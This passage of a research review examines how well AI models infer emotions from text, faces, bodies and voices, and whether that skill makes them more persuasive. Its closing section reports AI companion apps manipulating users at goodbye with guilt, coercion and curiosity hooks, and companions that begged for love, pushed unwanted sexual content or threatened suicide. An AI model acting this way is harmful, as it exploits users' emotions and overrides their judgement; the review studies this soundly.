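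A model can still misjudge people's average ratings when context matters. *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (2025) compared estimates from Google's Gemini with people's emotion ratings of 550 videos. The estimates agreed with the human ratings about as well as people agreed with one another, but Gemini often relied on surface features and made errors when context could change a video's emotional meaning.

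### Signals from the body

Text and video reveal little about the individual, and bodily signals might reveal more. Coles, Perz and colleagues organised a competition to test how well such signals predict self-reported feeling (*Big team science reveals promises and limitations of machine learning efforts*, 2025). Thirty volunteers at a German robotics institute had watched eight videos meant to cause fear, boredom, relaxation or amusement. Throughout, they used a joystick to report how pleasant and how energetic they felt, each on a nine-point scale. Sensors recorded their heart activity, breathing, sweating and skin temperature, and the activity of the muscles used to smile and frown.

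Twelve teams built models to predict the joystick ratings from the sensors. In four separate tests, each team's models had to predict ratings from new people, for new emotions, for new videos, and for later parts of the same videos. All 48 results were better than random guessing.

Random guessing is very easy to beat, though. If someone's feelings stay near the middle of a nine-point scale, a random guess will miss by two points on average, whereas always answering "five" will hardly miss at all. The organisers therefore added a second baseline, which ignored the sensors and always predicted the average rating in the training data. Only 22 of the 48 results, or 46%, beat it:

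| What was new in the test | Teams that beat the average, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| People | 7 |
| Later parts of the videos | 7 |
| Emotion | 5 |
| Videos | 3 |

A model can also beat the average without learning anything from the sensor data, so the organisers replaced that data with random noise for three of the most promising models. Accuracy fell in all but one test, which shows that the models had mostly been using the real signals. But the real signals never improved a prediction by more than 0.33 points.

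This is a weak result for an industry that hopes to track emotions with wearable sensors. The dataset was small and many teams wanted more time or more powerful computers, so the result doesn't prove that the body reveals little about feeling. Still, the models didn't get far beyond the average, even though the sensors measured the smiling and frowning muscles directly.

Much higher figures from earlier research are hard to compare with these. Coles and colleagues describe one study that reported 90% accuracy for pleasantness and 97% for arousal. Its single participant looked at emotional photographs, and the system's predictions were scored against other people's ratings of those photographs. These figures therefore don't measure how well the system predicted the participant's own feelings.

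The competition didn't test human observers, so we can't conclude from it whether AI predicts emotions better than people. The results show that a system can beat chance on every test and still be no more useful than guessing the same number every time.

### People who know the target

No study has yet shown that AI predicts what a person says she feels better than people who know her do. The students in Oded and colleagues' experiment were a random sample, not friends of the storytellers. Li and colleagues made the closest comparison, with strangers who shared the author's age group, gender and race, but sharing these traits is very different from knowing someone. They also gave the models those three facts about each author, and the models' scores barely changed.

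AI can also be compared with experts in the subject. In *Exploring the Capacity of Large Language Models to Assess the Chronic Pain Experience*, experts and GPT-4 read the same written accounts by patients of living with pain and rated how severe it was. GPT-4 came close to the experts but did not beat them. The experts' ratings correlated at 0.44 with the patients' own answers to a depression questionnaire, compared with 0.35 for GPT-4. For a questionnaire about the impact of the illness, the correlations were 0.41 and 0.36.

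A proper test would ask a friend, a stranger and a model to predict what the same person says she feels. The friend might not win, given how poorly partners did in the research on couples. But a friend may know that this person goes quiet when she is angry, which averaging over strangers won't reveal. A model with years of her messages might learn it too, so the researchers would have to decide how much of her history to give it.

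### How far to trust the reports

All of this assumes that people report their feelings reasonably well. Li and colleagues found that some people ticked "neutral" for their own posts even when the posts were full of emotional language. Nobody could check the labels, so the researchers kept some that looked spurious. Tak and Gratch point out that people asked to recall an emotional event tend to remember intense ones, and may misremember what they felt. *Bridging the behavior-neural gap* tests whether traditional rating scales are the reason self-reports are limited at predicting brain activity.

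Because self-reports can be wrong, a model may be right when it disagrees with one. But errors in the reports lower the scores of both models and human observers, and they don't show that the model was right in the cases where it disagreed. If the reports were worthless, they couldn't be used to show that AI is better than people.

Errors in how people report their feelings might even make language models seem more accurate than they are. People often describe their feelings in stock phrases, which a model trained on millions of such descriptions is good at guessing. If most people who lose a job say they are "devastated", a model can correctly predict that word even for someone who says it but is secretly relieved.

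Coles and colleagues chose self-report because it comes closest to the experience of emotion, which is what emotion researchers usually want to know about. That seems a good reason to keep it as the main measure, and researchers can address its weaknesses in several ways.

Researchers can ask people about the same experience more than once. If the two reports correlate at 0.7, no system can be expected to correlate with either one at more than about 0.84, the square root of 0.7. A system that reached 0.6 would therefore be doing better than it appears. Averaging the reports also removes some of the error from careless answers, but it won't help with someone who is proud of staying calm and plays down her anger every time.

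Researchers can also combine several measures. If someone denies being afraid while her heart races, her voice shakes and she edges towards the door, most people would doubt the denial. The competition suggests that bodily signals alone are too weak to justify rejecting what someone says she feels, so researchers would need several kinds of evidence that agree.

Brain scans of observers don't yet provide an independent check either. *Neural signatures of emotional inference and experience align during social consensus* used one model of brain activity to predict what targets said they felt and another to predict what observers inferred. The two models' predictions correlated at 0.64 when observers were accurate and 0.28 when they weren't. Some of this difference is almost inevitable, because an accurate observer gives nearly the same ratings as the target.

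The most convincing check would be against later behaviour. Suppose employees report how they feel about their jobs, and a model's predictions of their feelings, based on their messages, often differ from those reports. If adding the predictions to the reports improved forecasts of who resigns, the predictions would contain information that the reports lacked. That information might not be about feelings, because messages about a job interview also predict a resignation. Researchers would need to make a second forecast from the same facts without emotion labels, and see whether adding the labels improved it.

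## Do high scores carry over to new people and situations?

Anyone who uses a model to predict emotions will apply it to people and situations that were not in the tests. A high score might not carry over to them for four main reasons. The test answers may have been in the model's training data, the model may make more mistakes with some groups of people, the test material may be unusually clean, or the test may measure a narrower skill than its name suggests.

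### Has the model seen the exam?

Language models learn from huge collections of text, and anyone can download the full item lists of three of the five emotional intelligence exams from the addresses in Schlegel and colleagues' paper. A model that has stored the answer that Alfonso feels relief can give it without working out why he feels that way.

One way to check whether a model saw a test in training is to ask it to recite the test. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) gives a model the name of a psychological questionnaire and an item number, then measures how close the model's version is to the real wording. An accurate recital is strong evidence that the model saw the test, but a failed one proves less, because a model may have learned an answer without being able to reproduce the question.

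Researchers can also change the test items and see whether the score falls. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) did this with MMLU, a widely used general-knowledge exam. Changing the surface form of the questions lowered the accuracy of six models by 7 percentage points on average, and by almost 20 in law and ethics.

MMLU doesn't test emotions, but these figures give a rough idea of how much scores might drop. The models' 18-point lead on the two exams about what someone feels would shrink to 11 points if they lost 7, and would disappear if they lost 20.

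*GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes* (2024) compared GPT-4o with people on the multiracial eyes test, using both upright and upside-down photographs. GPT-4o beat people on the upright photographs. On the upside-down ones, people did worse but stayed above chance, while GPT-4o fell below chance. GPT-4o may have memorised the upright pictures, but it is equally possible that it had seen few upside-down faces. Either way, most cameras capture faces upright, so the result matters less in practice than it might seem to.

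The cleanest check is to write new items, as *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* recommends. The evidence here is fairly favorable to the models. GPT-4o kept its lead on the newer eyes test, and GPT-4.1 predicted new ratings of film clips well. The models scored low on FACET's new items, but without human scores, we can't tell whether they had lost an unfair advantage or the questions were just harder.

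Researchers could also give other companies' models the 105 items that ChatGPT-4 wrote for Schlegel and colleagues. Those items are now public too, so this test would rule out memorisation only for models trained before the paper came out in May 2025. Memorisation may well have raised some of the headline scores, but it seems unlikely to explain the models' whole lead over people.

### Do the errors depend on who is involved?

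*Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* (Okawa, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that Meta's larger Llama models group emotions much as psychologists do. For example, when a model gave "optimism" a high probability as the emotion in a sentence, it tended to give "joy" a high probability too, but a high probability for "joy" less often came with one for "optimism". The researchers therefore placed optimism under joy.

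The next experiment tested whether accuracy varied with the identity given in the prompt. GPT-4o wrote 20 scenarios for each of 135 emotion words without using the word, and Llama 3.1 405B tried to name the emotion. With no identity in the prompt, Llama gave the exact word only 15% of the time, but its answer was in the correct one of six broad groups, such as anger or fear, 87% of the time.

The researchers next had Llama answer as a particular kind of person, by completing sentences such as "As a woman, I think the emotion involved in this situation is". Accuracy was lower for female, Black, low-income and less educated personas than for male, White, high-income and highly educated ones. It was lowest for low-income Black women. When Llama answered as an Asian person, it often labelled sadness, fear and anger as shame. When it answered as a physically disabled person, it labelled 26.5%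 of all emotions as "frustration".

The identity belonged to the observer, not to the person in the scenario. The results therefore show how Llama imitates different people's judgements, not that it misreads Black women more often than White men.

Okawa and colleagues also had 60 people sort one scenario per emotion word into the six groups. Women tended to mistake anger for fear, and Black participants tended to mistake fear for anger. Llama made the same mistakes to a lesser degree when it imitated them, which suggests that the model had partly learned real differences between groups. But only 16 participants were Black, and only two were Asian, too few to confirm that Asian observers tend to mistake other emotions for shame.

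Calling these answers mistakes is also questionable, because the correct answer was the emotion GPT-4o had been told to write about. If many Black readers see anger in a scenario meant to convey fear, the scenario may convey both.

Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, tested models in conditions closer to everyday use, since many chatbots now remember facts about their users. They gave 15 models the STEU, first without any information about the user and then with a profile of an advantaged or a disadvantaged user. The profiles should have made no difference, because the questions were about other people, such as Kevin, who gets an unexpected promotion. The researchers had also removed nine of the 42 items because some annotators thought the answer might reasonably depend on a person's background.

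| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 91% | 80% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% | 82% | 77% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 85% | 65% | 62% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 76% | 71% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 64% | 70% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64% | 59% | 66% |

Scores changed significantly in at least 11 of the 15 models, usually for the worse. Six models did significantly better with advantaged users than with disadvantaged ones, and Qwen2.5 7B did the opposite. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.2, the gap between the two kinds of user was much smaller than the drop from adding any profile. Llama 3.2 fell about 20 points, to close to the 60% that people averaged on the full test.

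This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to apply the exam results to a chatbot with a memory, but it may be fixable. Fang and colleagues trained two small models on 500 examples that favoured answers ignoring irrelevant personal details. Before training, one of them, Gemma-2-2B, scored 5.5 points higher with advantaged users. Afterwards, it scored 2.3 points higher with disadvantaged users. Its accuracy also rose by 10 points, but it became somewhat worse at following instructions.

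People are biased too, so a biased model may still be more accurate than they are. But Fang and colleagues didn't give the profiles to any human test-takers, so their study can't show whether it is. People might have found it easy to ignore a stranger's biography when answering a question about Kevin. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* points out that the STEU has Western rules about showing emotion built into it, so the test can't show how well the models do across cultures either.

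### Covered faces, film scenes and voices

*Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing's detection of emotion–behavior relationships* (Shepelenko, Kosonogov and Shestakova, 2026) reports a study in which 88 people were filmed as they looked at 32 pictures of dogs and decided how much to donate for each. FaceReader, a commercial program, estimated from their faces how pleasant their feelings were. The participants later saw the pictures again and rated their own feelings.

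About half of them wore electrodes on one side of the face, held on by tape that covered 10–12 square centimetres above the eyebrow and on the cheek. For the others, the researchers calculated FaceReader's scores with and without baseline correction, which subtracts the reading from the second before each picture appeared. The correction helps because some people look rather gloomy at rest.

| Recording | Correlation with self-reported pleasantness | Correlation with donations |
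|---|---|---|
| Uncovered face, with baseline correction | 0.87 | −0.83 |
| Uncovered face, no baseline correction | 0.71 | −0.65 |
| Partly covered face, with baseline correction | 0.46 | −0.51 |

(The correlations with donations are negative because people gave more for the dogs that made them feel worse.)

The tape may not explain the whole drop. FaceReader sampled the taped faces half as often, and a few people in that group had glasses or beards. Even self-reports, which the tape could not have obscured, predicted donations less well in the taped group (−0.77 compared with −0.96). Still, a scarf or a hand on the chin could plausibly cause a similar drop. Baseline correction is also harder outside a laboratory, because someone using a camera in a shop can't tell when a customer's feelings are about to change.

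The high figure of 0.87 comes from averages for each picture, not from individual people's readings. Suppose that the picture accounts for only 10% of the variation in FaceReader's readings of one person. The average reading of 45 people would then have a reliability of 0.83, by the formula for combining raters. That average could correlate with the picture's true effect at 0.91, while one person's readings would correlate with the true effect at only 0.32. A charity could therefore find FaceReader very good for identifying which picture makes people sad, but poor for judging whether a particular donor is sad.

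Shepelenko and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which FaceReader distinguished joy from anger when people deliberately copied expressions. It failed to detect changes when people suppressed their emotions or simply watched, although electrodes on their facial muscles detected them.

The researchers didn't ask human observers to judge the taped faces, so these results don't show that people would have done better. A system can be less accurate on covered faces and still be more accurate than people.

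Conversations give a system more information than a face does. *Emotional capabilities evaluation of multimodal large language model in dynamic social interaction* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used two-person dialogue scenes, each 30 seconds to two minutes long, from 15 Chinese films, including *Infernal Affairs* and *Lost in Thailand*. It compared how people and models distributed their answers across 16 emotions in a recognition task and a prediction task.

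In the recognition task, anger made up 11% of people's answers on average, compared with 4% of GPT-4's when it worked from images and 8% when it worked from text. In the prediction task, surprise made up 13% of people's answers, compared with 5% for GPT-4 with both images and text and 1% for Claude 3 Haiku. Both models used "confusion" more often than people did. These averages don't show how often a model was right about a particular line, and both models are old, but they suggest that a model can tend to label people as confused where viewers see anger or surprise.

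A more recent study, *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone* (Piterman, Dery and colleagues, 2026), separated the cues. It tested three of Google's Gemini models on restricted-access recordings, which the models were less likely to have trained on.

| | Gestures | Voices |
|---|---|---|
| People | 77% | 45% |
| Gemini 2 Pro | 71% | 47% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 65% | 45% |
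| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60% | 36% |

The two newer models matched people on voices, but all three were worse than people on gestures. Much of the shortfall came from negative emotions. Gemini 2 Pro recognised 85% of positive gestures and 59% of negative ones, compared with about 76% and 77% for people. No model recognised "hurt" from gestures. A system that recognises excitement but misses distress would be a poor choice for a mental health service, even if its overall score was close to a person's.

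Piterman and colleagues used only 36 gesture clips and 42 voice clips, so a few difficult items could have had a large effect. Google has since released newer models. But their results are better evidence of how well such systems recognize emotion in voices and gestures than written exams are.

### When the question decides the score

Test conditions can make models look worse as well as better. EmoNet-Face is a set of computer-generated faces that psychology experts rated for 40 emotions. The paper introducing it concluded that general-purpose models did no better than guessing on average. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) found that much of this failure came from the instructions. One prompt required exactly 25 emotions for every face, so a model that detected three had to list 22 others it had not detected.

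The effect was dramatic. On the five emotions that the experts agreed about most, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored −0.001 with that prompt and 0.432 with a different one. (The measure is a weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.)

Hallmen and colleagues then tested eleven small models that anyone can download. They asked a separate yes-or-no question about each emotion, instead of asking for a written list, and recorded the probability that the model gave to "yes". The models' average agreement with an individual expert rose from 0.425 to 0.553. Two experts agreed with each other at 0.468, and all eleven models now scored higher than that.

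Averaging may again explain much of this apparently superhuman result. When the researchers averaged three experts' ratings and compared the average with the fourth expert's ratings, agreement was 0.563, and only one model did significantly better. The models' scores also depended on a statistical step that used other expert ratings to convert probabilities to the experts' scale. Without this step, only two models significantly beat the agreement between two experts.

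The new method helped much less with real people. On 2,052 photographs of people posing six expressions, it raised accuracy by 3 percentage points on average, but it lowered accuracy slightly when the researchers removed the neutral expression. Someone who uploads a photograph to a chatbot gets a written answer rather than a table of probabilities, so the lower score may be more relevant to them.

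AIMultiple, a technology-review site, gives a rough idea of how the larger 2026 models do on faces. It reports that twelve of them scored 51% to 67% on 70 photographs, with no statistically reliable difference between any two. It doesn't report human scores, and all twelve models' answers differed from the official label on five photographs, so some labels may be wrong. The models scored lowest on anger, at 22%. In Hallmen and colleagues' study, anger was also the only one of the five main emotions on which the models, on average, didn't beat the agreement between two experts.

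### From naming an emotion to explaining it

A person who loses money because a partner broke a promise may be angry at the partner or regret trusting him, depending largely on whom she holds responsible. Yeo and Jaidka (2025), in *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal*, tested whether language models use this kind of information.

The researchers wrote 432 short stories based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two people can cooperate or betray the other. The stories were set in a game show, a business deal and a relationship. They varied in what the two people did, whether the character thought the result was fair, and who she held responsible. Four models then chose her emotion from six options. The researchers took the correct answer from appraisal theory.

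The models scored between 52% and 58%, compared with 17% for guessing. Their ratings of how strongly the character felt each emotion were influenced by what happened and whether it was fair, but responsibility made little difference. Some models, such as Google's Gemma, rated anger high whenever a story mentioned unfairness, whatever had happened.

Yeo and Jaidka also gave the models an emotion and asked what had led to it. The models tended to associate anger, disappointment and regret with the same event, in which the character cooperated and the other person betrayed her. They seldom chose mutual betrayal, although that is bad for her too. When the researchers asked who was responsible, Llama's answers didn't differ significantly between emotions, and the other models didn't reliably match emotions with the right kind of responsibility.

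The models' scores are hard to judge because nobody knows how people would have scored. In Gandhi and colleagues' stories about danger, the theory's answer matched people's answers only 41% of the time, so a score of 58% against a theory's answers might not be bad. Three of the four models were small, and the fourth, OpenAI's o3-mini, is now old. Larger models may use information about responsibility better. Still, the study shows that a model can pick a plausible emotion without using one of the main facts that distinguish that emotion from similar ones.

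Training on one social skill doesn't necessarily improve another. Okawa and colleagues compared two versions of Mistral-7B, one with extra training on social tasks such as negotiation and persuasion. That version recognised surprise 33% of the time, compared with 20% for the other, but the two were about equally accurate on most other emotions. Only three of the 135 emotion words belonged to the surprise group, so the improvement amounts to about eight more correct answers in 60 scenarios.

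A skill is more likely to carry over between similar tests. The models' lead held across Schlegel and colleagues' five exams, which were all written multiple-choice tests, but GPT-5's skill at recognizing emotions on FACET didn't carry over to the Chinese conversations.

Research on theory of mind has found a similar gap. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments that distinguish predicting what someone will do from adapting to that person. Models that predicted well often did not adapt well, and many freely available models failed when the researchers made trivial changes to the task. For example, a model might correctly say that a betrayed player is angry, but in the next round offer him a deal he would accept only if he still trusted his partner.

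## Does better emotion prediction make AI more persuasive or manipulative?

To use someone's emotions to influence them, an AI system has to read what they feel, predict how they would react to each message it could send, and choose the message with the best predicted reaction. That message then has to change what they believe or do.

A gym member who tells the gym's chatbot that she wants to cancel may be angry about a price rise, embarrassed that she never goes, or worried about her knee. A discount might keep her if she is angry about the price, but would be useless if she is worried about her knee. Identifying her mood helps the chatbot exploit it only if some reply would make her stay and the chatbot can work out which one.

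Most of the tests in this debate measure only how well AI reads emotions, and predictions of how people will respond to a reply are less accurate than those readings. Suppose the chatbot's readings correlate at 0.6 with what members feel, and those feelings correlate at 0.5 with how well a given reply works. Predictions based only on the readings will then correlate with the reply's effect at about 0.3. The 0.6 is generous, since GPT-4's estimated correlation with a single viewer's feelings in the Turku study was lower.

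### What choosing the best message adds

A simple formula gives the average benefit of sending the message with the best forecast instead of a random one:

Gain ≈ r × σ × m

Here r is the correlation between the system's forecasts and the messages' real effects on this person. The standard deviation σ (sigma) measures how much those effects vary from message to message. If K messages are available, m is the highest value to expect, on average, among K random draws from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For ten messages, m is about 1.54.

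The formula works because the highest forecast among ten messages is about 1.54 standard deviations above the average forecast. Some of that gap is luck, since the forecasts are imperfect, so the message's real effect is only r times as many standard deviations above average. Multiplying by σ converts the result to points.

If σ is 2 percentage points and r is 0.3, choosing the best of ten messages gains 0.9 points. Doubling the accuracy to 0.6 doubles the gain to 1.8 points. These inputs are illustrative, as are the others in this table:

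| Variation between messages (σ) | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 | r = 1 (perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 2 points | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 5 points | 2.3 | 4.6 | 7.7 |

When σ is small, all the messages work about equally well, so even a perfect forecaster gains less than a point. Writing 100 messages instead of ten helps a little, raising m to 2.51 and the gain by 63%.

Reading people helps with only part of σ. If a discount works best on every member, the gym can find this out by trying each reply on a few hundred of them, and the chatbot can then offer discounts without knowing how anyone feels. Emotion prediction helps when the best message varies with the person or their mood.

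Some evidence suggests that which appeals persuade people depends on their mood. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) describes a 2004 experiment by DeSteno and colleagues, in which sad people responded more to appeals about hardship and angry people to appeals about wrongdoing, even when both appeals supported the same policy. The pattern was clearest among people who enjoy thinking hard. It was weak or absent among the others, so matching an appeal to their mood would help a persuader little.

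### Does personal information help?

The largest experiment on chatbot persuasion measured several of these quantities, though it used personal facts rather than emotions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Each model argued for a set position, and participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale. In the average condition, the conversation raised agreement by 9.4 points.

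The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. They gave some models the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it. They trained others on conversations that came with such opinions and nine further facts about each person, such as age, gender and party. In the third version, a separate scoring model used all this information to pick the most promising replies. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. Other changes did much more:

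| Change | Added persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Personalising the conversation | 0.4 |
| Using ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Picking the best of 12 replies at each turn (open models) | 2.3 |
| Using the newer of two versions of GPT-4o | 3.5 |

Two of the instructions that rely most on understanding the listener made the model less persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. They were moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which involves sympathetic questions and listening.

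Picking the best reply directly tests the third step. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a scoring model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's opinion. Using it to choose replies made open models, whose weights anyone can download, 2.3 points more persuasive. With commercial models, the gain was 0.8 points when it chose from 20 replies, and there was no gain when it chose from 12. They suggest that commercial models' replies may resemble one another more, which would mean a smaller σ in the formula.

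If each conversation had depended on a single choice, r × σ would have been about 1.4 points for the open models and 0.4 for the commercial models with 20 replies. The true figures per reply are probably lower because the scoring model chose a reply at every turn. It did not need to detect anyone's mood to do this, and with the open models it tended to pick replies with more factual claims.

A better-known trial seemed to show that personal information matters a great deal in persuasion. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) matched Americans with another person or GPT-4 for a short online debate on questions such as whether the penny should stay in circulation. In some debates, one side received the opponent's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation, but no emotional information.

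*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) found that when GPT-4 had personal information about the person it was debating, its odds of increasing that person's agreement with its position were 81% higher than a human opponent's. Without the information, its odds were 22% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Human opponents did no better when they had the information.

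Comparing GPT-4 with and without personal information shows what the information added. The published paper reported a statistically significant difference, but Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) withdrew that claim because of a calculation error. The corrected estimate is 49% higher odds with the information, with a confidence interval from 3% lower to 128% higher, so the trial is compatible with either a large benefit or none. Salvi told PsyPost, in *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality*, that his team had found no sign in the wording that GPT-4 argued differently when it had the information.

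The evidence for tailoring is more favourable. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) reported seven sub-studies in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, in which ChatGPT's tailored messages changed attitudes and intentions in marketing, politics and health. The messages targeted lasting traits such as personality and moral values, which may predict reactions better than age or employment.

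Together, these trials suggest that personalisation makes AI more persuasive, but usually by less than using a better model or more facts. They can't show why the effect is so small. The same argument may work best for nearly everyone, or demographic facts may be poor predictors of which argument will persuade a particular person. Emotional information might be a better predictor, because it changes as the person reacts to the chatbot.

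### A trial with heart rates

The closest test of that idea so far is *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, November 2026), a small experiment in which 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets discussed their opinions with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued the opposite. The headset measured heart rate and pupil size throughout. In half the conversations, the chatbot received these measurements with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone.

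Each participant had four conversations with the chatbot. In the first two, before the researchers told them about the sensing, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it received the signals and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all the conversations, participants moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 with the signals and 12 of 46 without them.

This is a large difference, but accurate emotion reading may not have caused it. When the chatbot lost the signals, it also lost the instructions to adapt, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Its replies also contained question marks less often when it had the signals (an average of 68% of replies, compared with 92% without them), and more assertive replies may simply sound more persuasive.

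A pilot study partly answers this objection. Judges saw signs of emotional adaptation in almost every reply when the chatbot had both signals and instructions, but in only 15% when it had the instructions alone. The signals clearly affected what it wrote, but a chatbot can react to a jump in heart rate without interpreting it correctly. Wei and colleagues themselves treat these signals as ambiguous. In the sensor competition that Coles and colleagues organised, fewer than half of the results beat a constant guess, even with far more sensors.

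The researchers could have checked whether heart rate data made the chatbot more persuasive by giving it another participant's heart rate. If it had been equally persuasive, the participant's own heart rate would not have mattered.

### Persuasion without reading people

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, separated reading people from persuading them. In their game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The persuader knows all the proposals' effects, while the target knows only some. To succeed, the persuader must reveal certain facts and withhold others, depending on what the target already knows and wants.

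The persuader could see this information about the target in some games and had to ask for it in others. The targets were a strictly logical program, people playing a role with assigned values, and people using their own values. The persuaders were human volunteers and OpenAI's o3, now an old model.

| Target | o3, hidden | People, hidden | o3, shown | People, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical program | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
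| People with assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

When o3 wasn't told what its target knew or wanted, it almost never persuaded the program, which responded only to the right facts. When the targets were people, it did at least as well as the human persuaders, although it rarely asked its targets what they knew or wanted and gave them more facts instead. Unlike the program, people also volunteered information and sometimes accepted a proposal when they had nothing to lose.

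The last row has the best evidence here that reading people better could make AI more persuasive. When o3 received exact information about what a target knew and valued, its win rate rose from 43% to 94%. But the 94% comes from only 18 games, and the difference is no longer statistically significant when Moore and colleagues relax their rules for excluding games. Information about emotions might also be less useful than information about knowledge and values.

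Reading people also seems to contribute little to AI's lead over expert persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, and let them choose the issues and prepare for hours. The project included newer models, among them Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In the first study, AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

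The researchers then slowed the AI down to human speed, with messages of about 50 words that took a minute and a half to arrive. Its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37 at full speed. If its lead had come from understanding people better, the AI should have kept some of that lead when writing short messages slowly. Slowing it down made people feel less understood, but lowered their ratings of its arguments almost twice as much.

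The debaters and other human persuaders had relied mainly on stories, shared values or sympathetic listening in 71% of their conversations. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones in which they relied on facts. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) suggests that models use mostly logic and evidence even when nobody asks them to persuade, while people rely more on emotion and social pressure.

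Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

Emotion might matter more for getting people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested eight strategies for getting people to sign real petitions, including one that tried to arouse emotion. The strategy that relied on facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures. It still raised the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for the best strategy.

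That range of 7.5 points suggests a standard deviation of about 2.6 points between strategies, some of which is sampling error. This is close to the σ of 2 in the earlier example, but it describes averages across everyone, so a campaign could use the best strategy without predicting anyone's emotions. The trial doesn't show how much the best strategy varies between people, which would determine the value of emotion prediction.

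The best strategy let the model combine all the other techniques and choose among them as the conversation went on. It beat the best single technique by 2.5 points. This gain may have come partly from fitting the technique to the person and partly from using several techniques on everyone.

### Appeals at the moment of goodbye

Persuasion is manipulative when it exploits or bypasses someone's judgement instead of informing it. False claims can do this without any emotional appeal. In the study of expert persuaders, people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many inaccurate claims the partner made.

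AI can also use emotion to manipulate people without having any information about them. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025) had language models rewrite arguments in more emotional language and found that this made people worse at spotting fallacies.

Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, provide a clearer example. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play the user on six popular apps, exchange four messages with the companion and then say goodbye, 200 times on each app. Five of the apps responded to the goodbye with a manipulative appeal 37% of the time on average, ranging from 14% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

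To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Everyone in a group received the same reply and could then leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes.

| The chatbot's reply to "goodbye" | Further messages | Further seconds |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 0.2 | 16 |
| It wants to say one more thing | 3.6 | 98 |
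| It grabs the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 |
| It demands an answer | 1.5 | 55 |
| It says the user is leaving too soon | 1.0 | 43 |
| It says it exists only for the user | 0.9 | 42 |

All five appeals worked, although none used any information about the individual. The chatbot only had to recognise a goodbye, which is easy enough that De Freitas and colleagues did it in real chat logs with a list of 60 phrases. A company could find out with an ordinary experiment that always promising one more thing would get 3.6 further messages, about twice the average for the five appeals.

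Curiosity explained the effect of the most successful appeal, and anger explained some of the replies to the others. Enjoyment did not explain why participants stayed. Many were also polite to the chatbot while trying to leave. In a further experiment, the curiosity appeal worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it seems to work without much of a relationship.

The harm in these experiments was small, since even the most effective appeal kept people talking less than a minute and a half longer than a neutral goodbye did. People who read the needy or coercive replies said they would be more likely to stop using the app, but the curiosity appeal did not have this effect. Better emotion prediction might therefore help an app avoid appeals that would annoy a particular user, even if it doesn't need such predictions to keep most people talking.

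Later research describes more serious cases in longer relationships. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. Some companions said they needed the user's care, pushed unwanted sexual content or begged for love. One threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up.

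These companions created intimacy partly by paying close attention to the user's point of view, so reading people well may matter more over months than over 15 minutes. The study can't show how common such behaviour is, because the researchers recruited some participants for having posted about their experiences online. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of five companion apps, also found many manipulative design features.

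Some evidence suggests that AI companions are not unusually hard to give up. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a trial that assigned 183 people to either chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming.

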